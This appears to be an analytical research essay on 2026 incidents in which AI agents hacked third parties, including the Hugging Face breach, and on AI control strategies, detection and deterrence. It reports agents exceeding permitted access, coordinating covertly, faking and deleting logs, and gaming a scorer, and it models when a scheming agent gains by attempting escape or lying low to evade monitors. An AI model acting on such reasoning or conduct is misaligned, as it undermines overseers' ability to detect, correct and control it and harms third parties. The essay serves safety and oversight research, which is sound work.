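Less serious cases have continued to emerge. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website and that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the police a false tip about a murder. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, reports that the Philadelphia police made the false tip public. It also mentions a failed, primitive attack on the US Department of Education's website. Transluce, a research laboratory,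 noticed the attack and tentatively linked it to OpenAI's agents.

The table can include only incidents that someone has discovered, so the longest delays are the most likely to be missing. Those incidents may still be in transcripts that nobody has searched. A table drawn up on 22 July 2026 would have been empty, although an agent had broken into a third party's machine six months earlier.

METR may be able to fill some of the gaps. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. By 9 September it had agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. AISI also planned to have METR review its case.

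METR does not appear to have published findings from either investigation by early December 2026. Its 5 November report on Anthropic was about how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the report as separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

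## Does being caught stop the next attempt?

A company that catches an agent can end its run, withdraw every copy of the model, study the attempt and use what it learns to recognise the next one. Redwood Research argues in *Catching AIs red-handed* that a model's chance of ever escaping drops sharply after the first few times it is caught. Safety teams should therefore concentrate on the period before the first catch, and count a catch as a success for their safeguards.

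The simplest plan in the essay is to use a model until someone catches it trying to escape, and then stop. A company might choose this over not deploying the model at all if it puts the chance of scheming at only 10%, and thinks a good alarm is worth paying for but not every precaution it would want around a known schemer. Or its staff might disagree about the danger and accept the plan as a compromise.

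### One catch exposes every copy

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, compared AI models with spies on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so Google can have one employee check another's sensitive work. Copies of one model are probably either all scheming or all not. A second copy is therefore a poor check on the first, but a company that catches one copy scheming learns that the others probably are too.

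Suppose a firm has 10,000 employees and 100 of them are spies. If the firm catches one, it learns little about who the other 99 are. If the firm runs 10,000 copies of a model and catches one scheming, it has good reason to distrust the other 9,999, and it owns the computers they run on.

When police arrest someone for misusing a downloaded model, the other people misusing it still have their own plans and their own copies, which nobody can withdraw. The arrest might make them more careful or scare them into giving up, but police learn who they are only if the arrested person was in contact with them.

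Shlegeris also points out that a company can spread the cost of a sting operation over every copy of a model. It can put the model through the same fake opportunity to misbehave thousands of times, and a single bad result is evidence against every copy. Google can't test one employee this way for a thousand hours a day, and whatever it learned would apply only to that employee.

### Learning from the attempt

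After catching a model misbehaving, investigators can look for more examples of the same behaviour, a step Redwood Research calls proliferation. If three copies of a model took part in an attack, investigators can change what the second copy saw and check whether it still takes part. They can also let the third copy continue in a simulation to find out what the plan was leading to.

Monitors improve with more examples of misbehavior. In *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, a later Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris reports preliminary experiments with probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. The probes became substantially better after training on just one real example of the model misbehaving. He thinks a single catch might even prevent most later attacks if it revealed a signal that copies of the model use to tell each other when to attack.

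A scheming model could try to exploit this by deliberately making clumsy attempts so that the company strengthens the wrong defences. Redwood Research doubts that this would work against a company that keeps its general safeguards in place, because the model would still have to make a serious attempt eventually.

Training the model on its failed attempts is riskier. The model may stop making them, or it may learn which approaches the company can detect and switch to others. Shlegeris would therefore often prefer to train a monitor on the first few examples and not let the model know it was caught. With hundreds or thousands of examples, he expects training the model would work.

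On his blog, thezvi, Mowshowitz rejects monitoring models and catching their increasingly skilful escape attempts as a medium- or long-term solution. He accepts that catching an attempt can help a company find an underlying problem, but he thinks a company that only patches each new symptom risks a serious failure later.

### From the first note to the breach

The events leading up to the Hugging Face break-in are a good test of these arguments, because OpenAI's staff noticed some of the agents' activity long before the agents attacked another company.

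On 12 May 2026, an agent in training needed a file it could not reach. According to OpenAI, it left a note on the company's internal package server, asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but OpenAI had given them a shared login for the server, so they could read one another's notes without breaking into anything. The next day, other agents began finding notes and adding their own.

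By 26 May agents were also using the server to reach the internet. Around that time, more than six weeks before the breach, an OpenAI team saw one agent posting on the message board and going online, both of which were forbidden.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package server. The alert came on 27 June, but staff let the run continue. Agents kept control of the server for more than a week.

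The agents' activity brought the server down late on 4 July. Responders investigated on 5 July, found an unauthorised account and altered settings, and realised that somebody had taken control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route to administrator rights. They brought a rebuilt server into service early on 6 July and reported the flaw to the software's maker the same day. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

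The agents' first attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt server failed. A later attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, about 47 hours after the server came online. By that afternoon, agents had found a new way to leave messages for each other.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face login credentials, which their owners had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. On 11 July agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

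Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. (Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.)

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about whether the attack had affected its data.

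On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual account activity on OpenAI's own research systems, which the agents had also been attacking. At first, nothing connected this activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. When the responders called Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

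OpenAI therefore linked its agents to the attack nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and announced this the next day. It might have taken longer if Hugging Face had kept the attack secret or had not exchanged information with OpenAI.

Investigators found only a handful of agents that even considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). With 1,200 agents on the board, a company that relied on one copy to report another would have had many chances to receive a report.

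### Why the agents were back within two days

The responders of 5 July caught a break-in to a server and acted quickly to fix the server. But OpenAI says its leaders did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied about the models.

Catching one attempt can be expected to stop later ones only if the company draws a conclusion about the model. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the attack while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. It later found that training had rewarded some agents for improvising ways to communicate. Erasing the board removed the agents' messages but did not change the model's weights, so each new copy started with the same tendency, and it took only one to find another way through.

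Even withdrawing the model would not have been enough without a thorough clean-up. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to regain administrator control. Any later agent could have used this material, whereas a lone misuser who gives up usually leaves nothing for others to build on.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, and OpenAI had not been running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. However, OpenAI tuned the monitors to this kind of behaviour after seeing it, so they may do less well on behaviour it has not anticipated.

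An earlier alarm would have helped only if staff had acted on it. A day would have been plenty of time to stop the agents if staff had paused the run within about half an hour, as OpenAI's new rule for the most serious alerts requires. If they had judged the run safe to continue, as they did on 27 June, the agents would still have had time to break in.

### What companies did after a catch

OpenAI's response after 20 July went much further than its response after 5 July. It ended the active runs of ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents had been taking, and then blocked new ones. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work using the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. In a July update, OpenAI (2026) described the model as deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers.

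On 29 July staff found one more version from the same family, which was little used, and shut it down too. It took ten days from the first alert to withdraw every copy, although only a few employees had ever used the main model. OpenAI is now developing tools that can find and halt test runs across the company by type of agent or task.

*Deployment corrections* (2023) recommends that developers prepare a range of possible restrictions, including blocks on specific users, in case a deployed model turns out to be dangerous. The framework leaves out open-weight models because developers largely can't enforce such restrictions on them.

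OpenAI also slowed the development of new models. It paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. The detection was only one reason for the slowdown. OpenAI was also worried about the hacking ability of its forthcoming Astra model, and might have slowed down for that reason alone.

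Anthropic discovered three break-ins by its own models in July and stopped its cybersecurity evaluations. But in mid-August it insisted that it did not need to slow down because its safety measures were sound enough, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI announced its pause a few days later. Both companies had recently caught their models attacking strangers, so catching an attack evidently does not determine how a company responds.

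The quarantined research model was never meant for sale, so OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence that a company will accept a loss. OpenAI says the work it did in response came at significant cost and delayed its frontier research. By late August, though, some research was slowly resuming under the new controls.

OpenAI has also withdrawn a system for more testing, even though this slowed the company's internal work. Mowshowitz quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who called it a "well loved system" and thought its withdrawal was a good sign for safety.

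GPT-5.6 Sol is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that catching one copy of a model leads to every copy being withdrawn. Agents running this model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to them. OpenAI still kept GPT-5.6 on the market.

It had a reasonable argument for doing so, because the agents in the test ran without the instructions and safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks computer systems outside its task, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal set-up. It also found that the software that reviews risky actions for customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

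A hundredfold reduction can still leave many attempts if the model is used heavily. If the rate fell from one task in a hundred to one in ten thousand, a million similar tasks would still include about a hundred attempts. These rates are invented, and most customers' tasks are much less likely to prompt an attempt than an impossible hacking exercise. OpenAI was in effect relying on its safeguards to stop the remaining attempts.

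### Did the agents mean it?

Redwood Research's plan calls for a shutdown when a company has strong evidence that its model is scheming. The attack on Hugging Face is among the best-documented cases of AI misbehaviour so far, but it is debatable whether even that attack provides such evidence.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They found that agents had worked hard to fake, edit and delete records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully made one command look like another. This sounds like behaviour aimed at escaping human control.

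But the agents were mostly trying to fool software. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that were the answers to their tests. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to make their answers seem legitimate. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so the agents could have submitted the codes straight away.

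The faked commands the investigators found were small experiments that anyone could easily spot. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the most serious examples, an agent submitted a malicious software change with a misleading description.

People can therefore accept all of these findings and still disagree about what they imply. OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot, but also an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents astray. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, considers it a major warning shot and possibly the last we will get.

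The agents also showed that copies of a model can behave differently. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board did not join the attack. Some left after writing that it was unethical, and one destroyed material to stop others from transferring private data. Most of the 500 ran on the same model as the attackers. Identical weights gave the copies the same tendencies, but their tasks and the messages they read affected what they did.

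A company that wanted to keep using a model could cite this variation to blame the test or the messages for the bad behaviour, and it would be partly right. Redwood Research replies that a model that deliberately does harmful things is worrying even if it isn't scheming. That seems correct for Hugging Face, since the intruders' wanting only a good score didn't make its servers any safer. But a board deciding whether to give up a profitable product may want to be told that the model was hostile, and the evidence may never show that.

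Replaying the incident can narrow the disagreement, as Anthropic's experiments on its own models did, but it takes time and skilled people. Greenblatt and the METR researchers used about $400,000 in computing credits on this one investigation and still had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they considered often unreliable. A company with hundreds of doubtful cases a month could examine only a few this closely.

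### Why a company might keep a caught model

Redwood Research expected resistance to a shutdown. Customers may have contracts that penalise the company whenever a model is unavailable, and many people with a stake in the model will oppose losing it. Redwood Research therefore advises companies to commit in advance to a shutdown if they find evidence of an escape attempt, and to write an exception for such evidence into their contracts.

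Shlegeris argued in 2024 that developers might keep using a model without good reason after catching it trying to escape. In his later *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, he writes that his earlier work mostly assumed a developer would stop using a model once confident it was scheming, and that this now seems rather unlikely. At best, he expects a company that keeps using such a model to put a much larger share of its resources into safety.

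He also thinks that carrying on could occasionally be justified. A careful company might need its best model to reduce the danger from other companies' AI systems, and stopping alone would leave AI development to competitors that did not intend to slow down. But any company can use this argument, because a careless developer is unlikely to consider itself careless and will also see its rivals' products as dangerous.

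Financial incentives make the argument more tempting. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has equally strong reasons to reassure investors that it takes safety seriously and to keep its products running.

Shlegeris estimates that a company that keeps using a scheming model after first catching it would add one to five times the risk it had already run by deploying the model, so a 1% risk before the catch would mean another 1% to 5% after it. He expects the company to have mostly solved the problem of escape attempts after between ten and a thousand catches.

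These estimates assume that the company learns from every catch. OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, yet the agents later did more damage than before. This differs slightly from the situation Shlegeris has in mind, because nobody at OpenAI had yet concluded that the model was misaligned. But it suggests that a company may learn very little from the first few catches if it treats them as routine server problems.

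Shlegeris stresses that deploying a known schemer is a desperate measure. Redwood Research sets out the least that a reasonable company should do on finding that a model in normal use is scheming:

- It should tell the public and stop virtually all use of that model and of every model at least as capable.
- It should resume only if independent experts with no conflict of interest conclude that doing so is the company's best way to reduce risk.
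- It should publish the decision, the reasons for it and the experts' names before it restarts.

These conditions would still apply if the company believed it had fixed the cause. Shlegeris doubts that companies would behave this responsibly.

OpenAI met part of this standard in July. It disclosed the incident one day after making the link and shut down the model most responsible, but it did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, which it describes as comparable in scale. OpenAI's own safety bodies reviewed its fixes, and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research had no mandate to judge whether those fixes were adequate. OpenAI could fairly reply that the standard is for scheming models in ordinary use, and that its agents were cheating in a test. Uncertainty about intent therefore also affects the response.

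Redwood Research's original plan also left out a moral objection that one of its authors later wished they had raised. If a model is scheming against the people who run it, it is more plausible that the model is unhappy with its situation, so continuing to use it might wrong the model as well as endanger the public.

### What the authorities ask for

Official guidance in the United States has so far focused on preparation. The government's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for adding AI to the procedures that public bodies and businesses already follow when systems fail. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on adopting AI agents carefully (CISA, 2026).

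NIST's May 2026 workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguish sharing information from reporting an incident. Companies, researchers and governments share information continually to learn from one another, while a report is a formal notice to a designated government body. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case by comparing stolen credentials, which is a form of information sharing.

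Some laws do require reports. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer has no duty to report an incident if nobody has recognised the traces it left.

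Most of the incidents that SB 53 covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. It is unclear whether the exception would cover agents that broke out of a test mainly to fool an automated scorer. The law requires the developer to report a covered incident, but not to stop using the model.

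The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It also lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, so a research model that never left its developer's own computers, like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, may fall outside these rules until the company decides to sell it.

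## Would an agent that fears detection try at all?

A company pauses a test or withdraws a model only after an attempt. An agent that expects this response may never make the attempt. An agent is deterred if it is less likely to try when it expects to be caught, whether or not it feels anything like fear.

Deterrence depends on the risk of detection that an agent expects, which may differ from the actual risk. A secret monitor may catch an agent but can't deter it, and an announced monitor may deter an agent even if nobody reads the alerts. Shlegeris's advice to avoid letting a model know that it was caught therefore helps catch later attempts but gives up some deterrence.

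### When trying beats waiting

Suppose an agent has an opportunity with the usual probabilities, *s* of success and *c* of a catch. Let *W* be its chance of eventually succeeding if it lets this opportunity pass. A catch ends all its future chances, and an unnoticed failure leaves *W* as it was. If the agent tries now, its overall chance of success is

*s* + (1 − *s* − *c*) × *W*.

This is greater than *W* only if

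*s* / (*s* + *c*) > *W*.

The left-hand side is the formula for unlimited monitored tries. It appears again because an unnoticed failure still changes nothing.

| Chance of success (*s*) | Chance of a catch (*c*) | Try now if waiting offers less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |

The first row describes the man with the downloaded model. He risks nothing by trying in private, so he should always try unless the computing time costs more than the attempt is worth. Once he acts against a real target, *c* is no longer zero because he may go to prison, so the law can deter him from acting even though it can't deter his private retries.

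The second row also describes an agent with *c* = 10% whose company withdraws the model only one in every ten times it catches it. A company known to keep using models after catching them therefore loses deterrence as well as protection.

Under the rule, an agent that is caught loses only its chances of success. An agent that also values staying in use would lose more. With *s* = 1% and *c* = 10%, the risk of being caught would deter the agent if the loss exceeded a tenth of the value of success, even if it had nothing to gain by waiting.

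### What an agent could be waiting for

Waiting helps the agent only if some later opportunity will have better odds than this one and the agent can recognise it.

*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) models an AI system trying to escape. The system meets a series of possible weaknesses in its safeguards, only some of which it can exploit. It tries to exploit one only when it is as confident of success as it ever gets, and it is shut down if caught. In this model, the ratio of its chance of escaping to its chance of being caught rises with its ability to tell which weaknesses it can exploit.

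Suppose an agent can exploit one opportunity in a hundred, and monitoring catches a tenth of its failures. If it tries every opportunity, it has about a 9% chance of succeeding before it is caught. If it is instead ten times as likely to try the opportunities it can exploit, trying 20% of those and 2% of the others, its chance rises to about 50%.

The selective agent also makes fewer attempts, five or six on average, spread over about 250 opportunities, whereas the indiscriminate agent makes about nine in a row. After 50 opportunities, the company would have caught the indiscriminate agent 91% of the time and the selective one 9% of the time.

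Barkan and colleagues estimated how selective real models might be by asking 15 of them to predict their success on programming questions, which stood in for weaknesses in the safeguards. They set the difficulty so that a model choosing at random would escape 5% of the time, and many of the models roughly doubled that rate. More capable models did no better than others once the researchers adjusted for task ability. But the questions tested whether a model could write correct code, and an escape would also require code that monitors don't recognise as malicious.

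### What a quiet record shows

A company that has caught no misbehavior may have a well-behaved model, poor monitoring or a misaligned agent that is waiting to act. Its clean record is more reassuring the less likely a misaligned agent would be to produce the same record.

In Redwood Research's example of a developer that puts the chance of scheming at 25%, a scheming model has a 9.5% chance of getting through deployment without escaping or being caught. If neither happens, the developer could lower its estimate to about 3%. But a scheming model as selective as the agent above would stay quiet through 50 opportunities 82% of the time, so the estimate would fall only to 21%.

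Redwood Research acknowledges that a low rate of attempts so far is weak evidence about how many will come later, because the model's circumstances may change, and a patient agent is waiting for such a change. However, Redwood Research also counts a deployment as acceptable if the model never escapes, whether or not anyone catches it. If an agent waits until the company retires it, the company has avoided the harm without learning of the danger.

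A company could learn more from a record with no escape attempts if it planted tempting opportunities to escape. Redwood Research suggests doing this by modifying some of the real tasks a model receives. If a patient agent had a 20% chance of falling for each fake opportunity, independently of the others, it would avoid ten in a row only 11% of the time. A record with no attempts would then be good evidence that the model is not such an agent. But if the agent recognises all ten fakes by the same flaw, ten tests give the company no more evidence than one.

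Fake opportunities could also deter an agent. Suppose a real opportunity has a 50% chance of success (*s*) and a 10% chance of being caught (*c*), so success is five times as likely as being caught. If half of all such opportunities are fakes in which every attempt is caught, *s* falls to 25% and *c* rises to 55%, which makes being caught more than twice as likely as success.

### What waiting costs the agent

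An agent that waits may run out of time, because the company may replace it with a newer model or improve its monitoring. Barkan and colleagues found that waiting for the surest opportunity is best only if the agent has unlimited time and doesn't care how soon it succeeds. Otherwise it may do better to accept an opportunity that gives it a lower chance of escaping.

Suppose the agent expects that a better opportunity would give it a 50% chance of success, but it isn't sure the opportunity will arrive before the company replaces the agent. Its present opportunity has *s* = 1% and *c* = 10%, so it should wait only if waiting gives it more than a 9% chance of success. That requires at least an 18% chance that the better opportunity arrives in time. If the company replaces its models often enough to bring that chance down to 10%, waiting gives the agent only a 5% chance of success, and it should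 try now.

Replacing agents frequently, or announcing that monitoring will soon improve, could push a strategic agent into risky attempts that the company has a good chance of catching. Neither would put much pressure on an agent that expected its successors to share its aims, since it could leave the attempt to them.

A strategic agent may therefore lie low or act hastily, depending on what it expects to happen later. We can't infer from the theory alone that a misaligned agent would lie low.

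### An agent that misjudges its chances

So far we have assumed that the agent knows its own odds, but an unreliable agent may also misjudge them. Suppose it believes *s* is 20% when it is really 1%, and correctly puts *c* at 10%. It will try whenever waiting offers less than a 67% chance of success, although it should try only when waiting offers less than 9%. If waiting would have given it a 30% chance, it gives that up for a series of tries with a 9% chance of success.

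In the simple model, overestimating its odds can only hurt the agent, and the company gains because the agent reveals itself early. But failed attempts can also do damage, as when OpenAI's agents brought down a server. And if the agent loses something besides its later chances when it is caught, overconfidence can make success more likely, because the overconfident agent still succeeds 9% of the time, while one that judged its odds correctly might never try.

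Overconfidence therefore makes agents harder to deter and easier to catch. Experiments on ordinary tasks suggest that it is common.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

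In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It earned a dollar for each job it completed and lost a dollar for each one it accepted and failed. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. They ran 512 such sequences. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned by the fifth offer to accept only about half, and its profits rose.

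Claude Sonnet 3.5 had become more cautious but no better at telling which jobs it could do. The models acted roughly rationally given their own estimates of their chances of success, so their poor results came mainly from overestimating those chances. This is some evidence that the prospect of a loss can deter models. But in the experiment, the models knew the penalty in advance and learned of every failure, whereas an agent considering a forbidden action may not know how likely it is to be caught or what would happen if it were.

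The third experiment used 499 longer tasks, in which models repaired real software over many steps and gave a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at predicting their success than those that didn't.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three newer models on 100 harder programming tasks. A separate copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the work. The copies that reviewed finished work were far too optimistic:

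| Model | Average prediction after the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Gemini's predicted chance of success before starting work averaged 99%, which made its predictions almost useless for choosing between tasks. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed task, GPT's advance estimates would be higher for the successful one about 62% of the time and Claude's about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks.

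An agent might instead start an attempt and abandon it if it began to go badly, but its confidence during the work may be a poor guide to when to stop. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude's estimates of its chance of success fell in 97% of cases, by similar amounts whether the work eventually succeeded or failed. Barkan and colleagues had found that Claude models became more confident as they worked, so the direction of the change seems to depend on the model or on how researchers ask for the estimate.

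More recent models are still overconfident, some much more than others. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. The open-weight GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On the harder set, all the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell. If this pattern holds for very hard tasks, an agent with a 1% chance of success could easily believe its chance was much higher.

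That is a long extrapolation, because the models in these experiments succeeded far more often than 1% of the time and nobody was trying to stop them. To estimate *c*, a strategic agent would also have to know about the monitoring as well as its own skill.

Training may reduce overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small model for confidence estimates that matched its results. The model got better at predicting early which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Predicting which tasks will fail would help a business decide when to call in a person. It could also help a patient agent, whose main problem is deciding which opportunities to pass up.

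### Do current agents behave as if deterred?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test of 898 tasks. Before the incident, 198 of them (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a previously solved one.

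The agents with the worst prospects were the most involved in forbidden activity, but this need not contradict deterrence. The 93% figure measures the difficulty of the assigned tasks, not the agents' chances of cheating successfully. An agent with an impossible task has almost no chance of succeeding honestly. If it only wants a passing score, *W* is close to zero, and under the rule it should try almost anything.

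Time may also explain part of the figure. OpenAI found that the longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to use the message board, and an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to find the board. Still, OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up on any task. Many continued attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct answer, because they believed a scorer would reject it.

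The risk of that rejection, which would have been a kind of detection, didn't make the agents give up. They also knew the attack was outside their task, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical hesitation very rarely limited what the agents did.

Some of the agents' decisions fit the rule surprisingly well, if success means passing the test and failure means losing a score. Organisers on the message board recruited agents for experiments likely to ruin the agents' own runs. They looked for agents that had little working time left or that expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One agent with a lot of time left hesitated, then agreed after reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero. Another dropped an experiment because it thought the risk to its score outweighed the benefit.

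Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents. It calls part of the behaviour recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. An agent that expected punishment would have had a reason to hide its actions or stop. But we can't tell from the lack of concealment whether these agents would have ignored a risk of detection, because agents that treated everything as an exercise may never have considered that risk.

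When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about the incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. This shows some sensitivity to an audience, but that sensitivity doesn't necessarily extend to the model's actions.

When Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. This looks more like obedience than deterrence, since the clues were about permission, not the chance of being caught.

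Deterrence and obedience are easy to confuse when a warning mentions both the rule and the monitoring. *LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (2025) found that models differed dramatically in how often they cheated after such a warning, though the test was highly artificial, so models may have recognised it as a test. The paper proposes removing the mention of surveillance to learn whether the explicit instructions explain why some models behaved well. Another test could keep the rule fixed and vary only the stated chance of being caught. A deterred agent would cheat less as that chance rose, while an obedient one would rarely cheat whatever the chance.

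### Why reckless agents tell us little about strategic ones

The agent in the theory has a goal that outlasts its current task, so it loses something if the company withdraws its model, and it can gain by passing up an opportunity. The agents in the 2026 incidents were mostly trying to finish an exercise before their time ran out. Withdrawing the model a week later would not affect that goal, so the threat of withdrawal gives such an agent no reason to stop.

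A strategic agent with good judgement might make five attempts in a year, so it would probably be missing from any list of incidents. A company might therefore wrongly conclude that misaligned agents are noisy and easy to find, because the ones it found made hundreds of attempts and wrote about them openly. The absence of strategic agents from the record is also only weak evidence that none exist.

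Agents at OpenAI kept going on tasks that no model had ever solved. The company would therefore be mistaken to rely on the theory and assume that similar agents with a 1% chance of success would be too cautious to try.

A model that is reckless in a hacking exercise might still be patient and strategic in ordinary work, where it has no time limit and may have more to gain by staying in use.

Remedies for one kind of agent may do nothing about the other. OpenAI names difficult tasks without a safe exit as one cause of the Hugging Face incident. If an agent could report without penalty that a task was impossible, it would have much less reason to cheat, even with no monitoring. A strategic agent would use the same exit and keep waiting.
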